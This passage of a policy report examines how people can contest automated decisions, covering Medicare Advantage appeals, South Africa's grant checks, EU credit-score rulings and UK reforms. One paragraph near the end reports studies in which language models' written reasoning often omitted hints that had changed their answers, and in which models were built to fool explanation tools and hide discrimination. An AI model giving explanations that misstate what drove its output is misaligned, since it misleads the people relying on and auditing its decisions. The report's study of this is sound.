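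The next table assumes that every overturned denial was wrong and varies the share of unappealed denials that were also wrong.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All wrongful denials | Share of all denials | Wrongful denials corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 million | 9% | 100% |
| 20% | 1.11 million | 27% | 34% |
| 50% | 2.19 million | 54% | 17% |
| 80.7% | 3.31 million | 81% | 11.5% |

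The last column corresponds to *a*, the share of errors corrected on appeal, in the harm formula at the start of this report. The published figures are compatible with both a system that corrects every wrongful denial and one that misses nearly nine in ten. CMS could find out which is closer to the truth by having independent physicians re-examine a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

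Denial rates are a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of authorisation requests, the highest share among the large insurers, and Humana refused 5.8%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Humana 2.2, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires authorisation for many routine services will approve most requests, which lowers its denial rate without helping the patients it refuses.

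CMS has not collected these figures by type of service, so they do not show how often insurers refuse nursing care, where a delay can do much more harm than for a routine scan. CMS is running a pilot this year to collect more detailed data.

### WISeR: prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required much less prior authorisation than Medicare Advantage. In 2024 there were about two requests per 100 members in traditional Medicare, compared with 170 in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing wider use of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington.

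WISeR covers skin substitutes for severe or chronic wounds, orthopaedic pain management, electrical nerve stimulator implants, incontinence control devices, and the diagnosis and treatment of impotence. According to KFF, CMS wants to use WISeR to test whether technologies such as AI can help carry out prior authorisation for services it considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse.

The WISeR services differ in how much harm a delay could do. A chronic wound may worsen while a patient waits for a skin substitute. Someone who waits for a pain procedure can usually still have it later, but a later approval does not make up for the weeks in pain. A wrongful approval can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient has surgery for an implant she did not need. A single standard for how quickly and cautiously the software should refuse care would therefore suit some of these services badly.

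An earlier prior authorisation requirement for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys saved Medicare about $650 million over four years and met the conditions for national expansion. But savings alone would not show that WISeR works, because a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals also saves money. Since WISeR covers only six states, researchers could compare rates of infections, hospital admissions and later operations between patients there and similar patients elsewhere.

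Appeal results would be hard to interpret here as well. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients or providers appealed 6.4% of denials and won 28.7% of those appeals, a success rate far below that in Medicare Advantage. But the rate ranged from 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services to 63.9% for medical equipment, so the gap between the two systems may largely reflect differences in the services they review.

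### Continuing care during an appeal

The most direct way to prevent irreversible harm is to suspend a refusal until someone has reviewed it. For a patient already in a nursing facility, the insurer would keep paying during the review. If she has to repay that money when her appeal fails, the protection works mainly for people who can afford the risk. Someone without savings may go home even though she has a good case.

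If the patient does not have to repay, the insurer pays for some unneeded care, and members and taxpayers bear the cost. The amount depends heavily on how long appeals take. Suppose an insurer decides to end 1,000 stays, 300 of them wrongly. Every patient appeals, and a day in the facility costs $372, the rate Clemens paid. If reviewers decide within three days, the insurer spends about $780,000 on the 700 patients who should have gone home, or $2,600 for each patient it would otherwise have wrongly discharged. If they take 30 days, the cost is ten times as high. An unneeded stay also occupies a bed that another patient may be waiting for.

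Fast review therefore makes continued care much cheaper, and it also helps patients whose care does not continue. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer standard prior authorisation requests within seven days instead of 14. A week is still a long time for someone who is ready to leave hospital but cannot safely go home. Shorter deadlines require more reviewers and may lead insurers to refuse requests when a document is missing. Insurers could limit these refusals by asking for the document first.

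Suspending a refusal is less help to patients like Buckner, whose care had not started. The insurer would have to pay for a provisional place in a nursing facility, or for extra nights in hospital, until the appeal ended. That may be reasonable for a few days of nursing care, but not for an implant, because surgery cannot be provisional. For such treatments, a quick and careful first decision matters more.

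Insurers can also decide coverage in stages. An insurer can approve seven days of care and then check how well the patient is walking, rather than deciding on day one that she will need 20. UnitedHealth's periodic reviews work roughly like this. This limits spending on unneeded care and lets the insurer use better evidence than a prediction, but it takes more staff time and creates more chances for mistakes. If each review wrongly ends coverage for 5% of the patients who still need care, four reviews will wrongly cut off about 19% of those who need to stay throughout.

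Repeated reviews are especially hard on patients who have just won an appeal. Kell received three denial notices in about three weeks, while she could not walk. If insurers needed evidence that a patient's condition had changed before issuing another denial, they could keep reviewing long stays without making patients argue the same case again.

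## South Africa's relief grant: an appeal that repeats the first check

Nearly everyone who appeals against a refusal of South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant loses, whereas most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, though sometimes too late to help the patient. The SRD appeal largely repeated the checks behind the refusal and barred new evidence, so most people would have lost whether or not the first decision was right. Officials instead attribute the losses to better checks on applicants.

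### Who can get the grant

The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for unemployed adults during the Covid-19 pandemic and has repeatedly extended it. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that about 8 million people receive R370 a month (roughly US$23). Applicants must be aged 18 to 59 and have an income of no more than R624 a month. The government adopted that limit in 2022, when it matched the official food poverty line. The line has since risen to R855, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026). Someone with an income of R700 a month therefore cannot afford enough food but has too much money to qualify.

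People apply online to the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA). Its software first checks government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, for signs that they have another source of money. SASSA also sends a list of applicants to the banks, which report whether the total paid into each person's account during the previous month exceeded R624. SASSA repeats this test every month for people already receiving the grant, according to an investigation by the group Open Secrets, published by the news site Daily Maverick.

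SASSA turned to the banks because the databases were out of date. Employers did not always update unemployment insurance records, and tax information could be 18 months old. Brenton van Vrede, who manages SASSA's grant operations, told Open Secrets that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded". Bank data are more recent, but they show only how much money arrived, not what it was for.

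When SASSA added the bank test in August 2020, about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant failed it. The agency agreed to reconsider using the test, but it became a regular part of the system. SASSA's current contracts with six banks run until July 2027 and extend the checks to other benefits, including child support, disability and old-age grants.

### A burial contribution counted as income

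Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother from Amanzimtoti in KwaZulu-Natal, began receiving the grant in 2021. In January 2023 SASSA told her she no longer qualified because the bank check had found additional income. The only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. She said she could no longer support her daughter or herself without the grant.

The bank was correct that R1,000 had entered Sibya's account and that this was more than R624. The mistake was to treat every deposit as money that Sibya could live on. The same method counts loans and cash held for a relative as income. If two members of a household pass the same R700 between their accounts, both can look too well off for the grant.

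Sibya's statement was one of 79 supporting a lawsuit by the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), an economic policy think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The rules quoted in his judgment gave applicants 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but they could not submit evidence or information they had not given SASSA when they applied.

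Under those rules, an appeal by Sibya would have gone roughly like this:

1. She explains that the R1,000 was for a burial. The tribunal cannot accept an undertaker's invoice, because she did not supply one when she applied in March 2021, almost two years earlier. The application form would not have let her upload extra documents anyway.
2. The tribunal still has her original application and the results of the automated checks. If it asks for another bank check, the software adds up the same deposits and again gets R1,000.
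3. The tribunal upholds the refusal, which enters the statistics as an unsuccessful appeal.

Complaining to SASSA's call centre would not have helped much either. Van Vrede said the call centre passed early complaints about bank results to SASSA's IT department, which asked the bank's IT staff whether the program had made a mistake. He thought errors were unlikely because the program only adds up deposits. Checking the addition would not have resolved Sibya's complaint, which was about what the deposit meant.

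Her burial money would have affected only one month's total, so she might have passed the next check. An outdated database entry can cause refusals for much longer. The bank result was supposed to take priority when it conflicted with a database, but applicants testified that SASSA had refused them because their names appeared in a database. The government expected people to update these records themselves. Twala called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

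### Where the 33% and 99% figures come from

When the government's appeal reached court in August 2026, the IEJ and #PayTheGrants cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion in the database checks and a 99% rejection rate for grant appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The two figures probably have very different origins.

The first is close to an estimate in a 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, and a team from the National Treasury. Officials had told the researchers that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Since many South Africans move in and out of work within that time, the report estimated that the checks would wrongly reject 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from the age of the data rather than by counting errors in a sample of real cases. The estimate also predates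 the current income threshold, so it is at best a rough guide to how many people the system wrongly excludes now.

The figure means that about a third of *eligible people* were refused, not that a third of *refusals* were wrong. The 2021 report suggested that the 4.5 million could account for almost all refusals at the time. If so, a refused applicant was very likely to have been eligible.

The government told the High Court that the databases were a useful tool, but Twala recorded that both sides accepted they were unreliable. The main dispute is over the bank test, which the Department of Social Development describes as one of its most effective and accurate methods.

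The 99% figure is close to the department's own numbers. In 2024 the department said that about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded, including some 112,000 in the previous financial year, according to the Graaff-Reinet Advertiser (2024). Those 112,000 successes would mean a 99% rejection rate if all 10 million appeals were from that year, but the total probably covers a longer period, since 2% of 10 million is 200,000. The litigants may also have had newer data.

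Officials do not dispute that appeals rarely succeed, but they explain it differently. John Mokoele, the department's director of social assistance appeals, told The Citizen that improved data validation had led the department to detect and exclude many applicants. He added that most people who appealed now realised appealing might not help, because the department was carrying out appropriate checks.

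### Why few successful appeals do not prove accuracy

The success rate of appeals depends on how many of the refusals were wrong and how many of those errors the appeal can detect. If appeals never overturn a correct refusal, then:

**success rate = share of appealed refusals that were wrong × share of those errors that the appeal detects**

The table applies this to 100,000 appeals, using invented numbers.

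| Wrong refusals | Errors the appeal detects | Successful appeals | Appeals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 99% |

The original decisions are very accurate in the first row and wrong half the time in the last, but an official who looked only at the rejection rate could not tell these systems apart.

An appeal that repeats the first check is likely to resemble the last row. It can catch a lost record or a temporary computer fault but will miss any error caused by the rule itself. In this respect, it is like a second employer that screens applicants with the same model as the first.

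In 2020 SASSA announced that updating the unemployment insurance database had allowed it to pay people it had previously turned down. Repeating the same check on the old database would have led to the same refusal, however many times they appealed.

Low success rates may also discourage eligible people from appealing. The department could then cite a falling number of appeals as further evidence of accuracy, even though people had given up.

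Appeal statistics also leave out people who never applied, since they have no refusal to appeal. In April 2022 the government made the grant online-only and lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350. Within a month, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate stayed at about 69%, so approvals fell almost entirely because fewer people applied. The lower threshold probably deterred some people from applying, and the online-only rule excluded others. The IEJ and #PayTheGrants estimate that the online system shuts out roughly 14% of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

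The department's interpretation could still be partly right. Appealing online takes little effort, so many people who know they do not qualify may try anyway. Then even a good appeal system would reject most appeals. A high success rate would not show how many refusals were wrong either, as the Medicare figures showed.

SASSA could test its interpretation by letting a randomly chosen group of appellants submit bank statements and explain their deposits, while the rest used the existing process. Similar success rates would mean the ban on evidence had made little difference, but if the first group won far more often, many of the existing refusals would be wrong.

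### The High Court ruling and the government's defence

Twala struck down the rules that authorised the database and bank checks. He held that "income" meant money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" meant other regular payments a person was legally entitled to. Neither definition covers Sibya's burial money. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, and he removed the ban on new evidence in appeals by changing "may not submit" to "may submit".

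The judge found the R624 threshold and the R370 payment unconstitutional because the government had let their value fall. But he let the government set the new amounts, and gave it four months to produce a plan for raising them. He also ordered a plan to deal with late and missing payments, because each month 10% to 15% of approved applicants were not getting their money.

The government defended the bank test mainly as an accurate check that helped prevent fraud. The Treasury argued that no other method could show people's income as reliably, and that without it the grant would in effect become universal. Twala agreed that such a large programme carried a serious risk of abuse and that the government needed safeguards. He also rejected the litigants' complaint about the application form, which asks people how they support themselves and how much money they received in the last month. But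 he objected to the use of checks that the government knew excluded eligible people.

The Treasury also said that appeals could correct wrongful refusals, and that the government could widen the process to allow more evidence. This weakened its defence of the first check, because a crude automated test is easier to justify if people can later explain an unusual deposit, and the existing rules did not let them. Twala recorded that the government's side had conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the IEJ, told Daily Maverick that only the Treasury had conceded this, not the department or SASSA.

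The government has a better argument about Twala's definition of financial support. Under that definition, someone whose uncle sends her R5,000 every month could still qualify, because she has no legal right to the money. A narrower solution would be to keep the bank test but, if an applicant's deposits exceeded R624, have SASSA ask her to explain them before refusing her. The litigants had proposed a different compromise in case the judge did not strike the test down. SASSA would have had to ignore bank results until it had fixed the problems to the court's satisfaction.

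Cost is also a serious difficulty. The government accepts that up to 18.3 million people may be eligible, and paying them all R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with a 2024–25 budget of R33.6 billion. The Treasury estimated that a narrower definition of income would cost up to R60 billion more a year. Twala considered the government's cost estimates speculative and concluded that it was using the checks to limit the number of recipients. The government denied this and said the online process was meant to prevent fraud.

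A limited budget can justify a smaller grant or a stricter income rule, within constitutional limits, but it is a poor reason to refuse people who meet the existing rule. Lowering the income threshold would at least let voters and courts see the cut and judge it. When the government lowered the threshold in 2022, the Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued, and the settlement raised it to R624.

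The government appealed against the whole ruling, and the appeal suspended the ruling's effect. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Sassa SRD grant* (Nemakonde, 2026) reports that the finance minister argued the government could not afford to do more. The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 but is waiting for the judgment before it completes a permanent basic income policy.

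### What a working challenge needs

To overturn her refusal, Sibya had to find out about it and which deposit had caused it. She then needed a way to show what the money was for, and a reviewer who could look beyond the bank's total. The answer had to come before she ran out of food, and if she won, the grant had to be paid. Each of these six needs corresponds to one part of a working challenge.

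| Part | What it requires | What the grant system provided |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns of the decision in time to act | Partly: SASSA told Sibya, but people who cannot apply online never get a decision |
| Reasons | The person learns which fact and rule led to the decision | Partly: SASSA cited additional income from the bank check |
| New evidence | The person can correct or explain the facts | Missing |
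| Different decision-maker | Someone else can reach a different conclusion | Partly: an outside tribunal, but with the same information |
| Deadline | The answer comes before serious harm | Weak: applicants had 90 days to appeal, but Twala expected long delays |
| Remedy | The person gets the money, and the agency corrects the cause | Weak: many approved applicants went unpaid |

Each part of an appeal depends on the others. The tribunal's members were professionals from outside the department and SASSA, but their independence helped little when they could not consider an applicant's explanation for a deposit. Allowing new evidence would not help much either if applicants did not know which deposit or database entry to explain. The next section covers European court cases on how much an organisation must disclose about an automated decision.

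The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that people could appeal only online. Someone who had borrowed a phone to apply would have had to borrow one again to read the decision and contest it. Letting people appeal at a SASSA office would help those without their own phone, and staff there could look at a funeral invoice or a letter from a former employer.

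When an appeal succeeds, SASSA should also correct the cause of the error. If an old employment record led to the refusal, SASSA needs to have it corrected, or the next monthly check may find it again. If the cause is a rule, such as counting burial contributions as income, SASSA should look for other people it refused for the same reason. Otherwise each of them must find the mistake and appeal separately, as people did under Robodebt.

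Speed is harder to achieve. Back-payment does not undo months of hunger, so SASSA could keep paying people while they appeal. But with 10 million appeals, even one extra monthly payment for each would cost R3.7 billion, about 11% of the 2024–25 budget. SASSA could limit these payments to people who, like Sibya, were already receiving the grant when a check found them ineligible.

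## European credit-score rulings: the right to know why

When a lender rejects an applicant because of her credit score, she may learn only that the score was too low. Buhle Sibya at least knew that a bank check had found extra income, and could guess that this meant the burial money. A credit score gives an applicant less to dispute, because it uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict how likely she is to pay. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, have strengthened applicants' right to an explanation.

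### Why a score is hard to explain

The effect of one input to a score can depend on another. Suppose a model deducts 30 points for each missed payment if the applicant has been in her job for less than two years, and 10 points otherwise. An applicant with a new job and two missed payments loses 60 points. She would regain all 60 without the missed payments, and 40 if she had been in her job longer. The two gains add up to 100 points, although she lost only 60.

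So there is no single correct figure for how many points her missed payments took off her score. One common convention, the Shapley value, averages each fact's effect over the orders in which the two facts could enter the calculation. It assigns 40 points to the missed payments and 20 to the new job. Another convention could divide the points differently, and a real model may have hundreds of interacting inputs.

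Companies also have reasons to keep their scoring methods secret. A competitor could copy a published formula, and applicants could manipulate the inputs. Often one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. The bank refuses anyone below a certain score but doesn't know how the score was calculated. The scoring company does know, but can say that it didn't refuse anyone.

### What GDPR Articles 15 and 22 provide

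Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin.

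Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, paragraph 1(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. To use this right against a credit agency, a person therefore has to show that the agency made such a decision about her.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

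The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

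The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The German judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that it is. This was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

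The CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and the scoring was clearly automated profiling. The effect was also significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

A narrower reading of Article 22 would have left people like OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision, so it would have owed her no information about the logic behind her score, and the bank generally did not have that information to give. Both companies could have avoided Article 22 because the arrangement involved three parties.

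The ruling meant that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided an exception, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German judges. The ruling did not establish that OQ's score was wrong or that she should have had the loan.

It also did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with a SCHUFA score below the usual cut-off. One refuses 990 of them, while loan officers at the other review the files and approve 400. The score would count as a decision for the first bank's applicants, but perhaps not for the second's. A scoring company may therefore need to know how lenders use its scores to tell which rules apply to it. The same reasoning could affect vendors of hiring software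 in Europe, which may argue, as Workday does in the United States, that their customers make the decisions.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person must learn

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret.

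The credit agency lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but the Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand the result. The agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, considered the agency's duty fulfilled. CK then sued the city.

The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least four things:

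- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

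The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much an explanation must contain, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens if it would reveal a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people cannot effectively use their Article 22 right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

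The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of the person's data the software used. Sending only a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, does not meet this standard. But a company cannot refuse to explain its system because it is complicated. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the "actual" assessment differed from the one she had received, the agency would also have to explain the difference.

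The court ruled that when a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This procedure would have helped the judges in the SyRI case, who never saw the government's risk model.

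CK may still be unable to verify an explanation herself, because a short summary leaves out the details an expert would check. She has to rely on an authority or court to do it for her, which can take a long time. When the CJEU ruled, more than five years had passed since the judgment she was trying to enforce.

### One loan refusal, explained three ways

An invented example shows how much depends on the type of explanation. Lena applies for a loan from a bank that requires a score of 550. The bank uses a simple formula without interactions:

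**score = 500 + 5 × monthly income in hundreds of euros + 4 × years in current job − 30 × missed payments − percentage of credit limit used**

Lena scores 524. The table compares her with a typical successful applicant, who scores 629.

| Factor | Lena | Points | Typical successful applicant | Points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | +120 | €2,600 | +130 | −10 |
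| Years in current job | 1 | +4 | 6 | +24 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Credit limit used | 40% | −40 | 25% | −25 | −15 |

The bank could send her the formula and her data. It could rank the factors by the last column, with missed payments first and time in her job second. Or it could give her a counterfactual, a small change that would have altered the result. With one missed payment instead of two, she would have scored 554 and got the loan.

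Suppose one of the missed payments belongs to another customer with a similar name. All three explanations could help Lena notice the mistake, but they help with different objections.

| Explanation | What Lena can challenge | What she cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with her data | Any wrong entry, the arithmetic, or the weight of a factor | Little, if she can follow the calculation |
| Ranking of factors | A wrong entry or an inappropriate factor near the top | Whether correcting it would have got her the loan |
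| Counterfactual | The refusal itself, if the stated change corrects an error | Whether other factors were wrong or unfair |

The formula is the most useful here only because it has four inputs. If it had hundreds of interacting inputs, few applicants could use it without an expert.

The usefulness of a counterfactual depends on who chooses it. The bank could truthfully tell Lena that she would have got the loan if she had used 14% of her credit limit instead of 40%. If her limit is €5,000, that means paying off €1,300. This is practical, but it gives her no reason to look at her missed payments, so she might pay €1,300 to make up for the bank's mistake. And if the formula included her sex, the bank would have little incentive to tell her that a man with the same record would have got the loan.

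A better explanation would list the data used and the most important factors, and give several counterfactuals, including one for each entry Lena could plausibly dispute. It could still fit on one page.

### Whether explanations match the model

An explanation is useful only if it accurately describes how the software produced the result. In CK's case, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the explanation was inaccurate. Companies often generate explanations with separate software that tests the scoring model from outside, and this software can be made to produce false ones.

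In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a company could hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for ranking the factors behind a model's output. Both methods alter a person's data many times and record how the output changes, but many of the altered records do not resemble those of any real person. The researchers built models that discriminated by race or gender when given realistic records but used a harmless factor when given altered ones. LIME and SHAP then often ranked the harmless factor first. The experiment does not show how often companies have hidden discrimination this way.

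Language models can write explanations of their own answers, but these are not reliable either. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions were not about credit, so these percentages may not apply to current lending software. They are still a good reason to test a plausible explanation before accepting it.

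Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to test. A regulator with access to the bank's system could enter Lena's record with one missed payment instead of two and see whether the score exceeded 550. The formula would not have to be published. A score above 550 would confirm that the second missed payment mattered, but not that the bank had disclosed every other factor that did.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

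The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a loan officer considers a score alongside other evidence, Article 22 may not apply, but Article 86 could.

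The right covers only decisions that use the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure. The Annex lists sensitive uses such as assessing creditworthiness. National or EU law can also create exceptions. A fixed-rule calculation like Robodebt's would probably not count as AI under the Act.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, argues that its practical effect may be limited because it overlaps with the GDPR. The broad interpretation of "decision" in SCHUFA increases that overlap, leaving fewer cases in which Article 86 applies.

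The duty to explain also falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank in a credit case. The CJEU noted in SCHUFA that a bank generally does not know how an outside agency calculated a score. Unless the bank obtains this information by contract, it may be able to explain only that the score was low and that the bank relied on it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which such a limited explanation would not do.

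The right to an explanation was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Amendments have since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so someone who asks for an explanation now may face a dispute over whether the right already applies.

### The UK's switch to permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, have generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions by solely automated means, meaning without meaningful human involvement, if they provide safeguards. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that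 the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

In the EU, a phone company can automatically refuse customers with low scores only under one of the three exceptions. In the UK, it can rely on its "legitimate interests", such as avoiding unpaid bills, provided the customer's rights do not outweigh them, but it cannot rely on the separate list of interests that the law has recognised in advance.

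The UK kept tighter limits on decisions based even partly on special categories of data. The person must have explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and using the data must also serve a substantial public interest.

These limits depend on the type of data, not on how much harm a mistake would do. They apply to an automated refusal that uses someone's health records but not to one based on income and missed payments, even if the applicant needs the loan to avoid eviction. Ministers can add safeguards by regulation, with parliament's approval. They can also specify which decisions count as significant or as having meaningful human involvement, which could widen or narrow the protection.

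### Arguments for and against the UK change

techUK, which represents technology companies, argued that the reform would help organisations automate low-risk decisions, which it considers the majority. Its examples are personalised services, faster logins and initial credit eligibility checks. The first two rarely have significant effects, so the old Article 22 would seldom have restricted them. The third is a better example of what the change allows, but CK's refusal began with a credit check, so it is hard to call all such checks low-risk.

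A stronger argument is that the old exceptions could block harmless or useful automation. A lender with a fast, accurate system might have been unsure whether automation was strictly "necessary" for a contract that an employee could also have assessed. The new rules let the lender use the system and focus on correcting mistakes.

The main objection is that these safeguards correct nothing unless people use them. The ICO describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The EU prohibition, by contrast, applies even if nobody objects, as the CJEU stressed in SCHUFA. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed only about one denial in nine. If rejected borrowers appeal as rarely, most wrongful refusals will stand even if every lender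 offers a good appeals process.

Organisations may also fail to provide the safeguards because they do not realise their decisions are automated, as the ICO found among recruiters, but the same misunderstanding would lead them to ignore a prohibition too.

Enforcement of the EU prohibition can also be slow. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and insufficient information about profiling (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The case concerned software that suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022, and began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of 171 of them. Uber says that people reviewed permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short (TechRadar, *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'*).

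Uber has appealed. Mills & Reeve cautions in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that the process would not necessarily have been legal under the new UK rules, because those also require information and a way to get human review. The UK reform would matter most to a company that offers both but cannot show that it needs to automate.

### Unfinished guidance and a proposed EU amendment

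The UK legislation requires "information about decisions" but does not specify how detailed it must be. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's draft guidance calls for information about the actual outcome and the aspects of a person's case that influenced it, and repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. This would bring the UK closer to the explanation that the CJEU required for CK. British courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it.

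The ICO consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The final version was due in the summer, but in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to consider in relevant cases. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

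The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 too, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights criticises the proposal in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, an interview by Vorniceanu (2026). She fears a company could call automation "necessary" for a contract just because it had designed its service that way. A lender that employed no loan officers, for example, could argue that it had no other way to decide.

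A first draft of the member states' position, from February 2026, would have deleted the change, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. That position would let organisations reject access requests if they can show that the person is abusing the right, for instance by sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The *Digital Rulebook* summary does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the deletion survived. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

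## Human review: whether staff catch the system's errors

EU and UK law both rely on human intervention to correct automated decisions. This works only if staff notice a mistake and have the power to change the result. Since November 2025, Australian aged care assessors have had no such power, even if they notice a mistake.

### An aged care tool without an override

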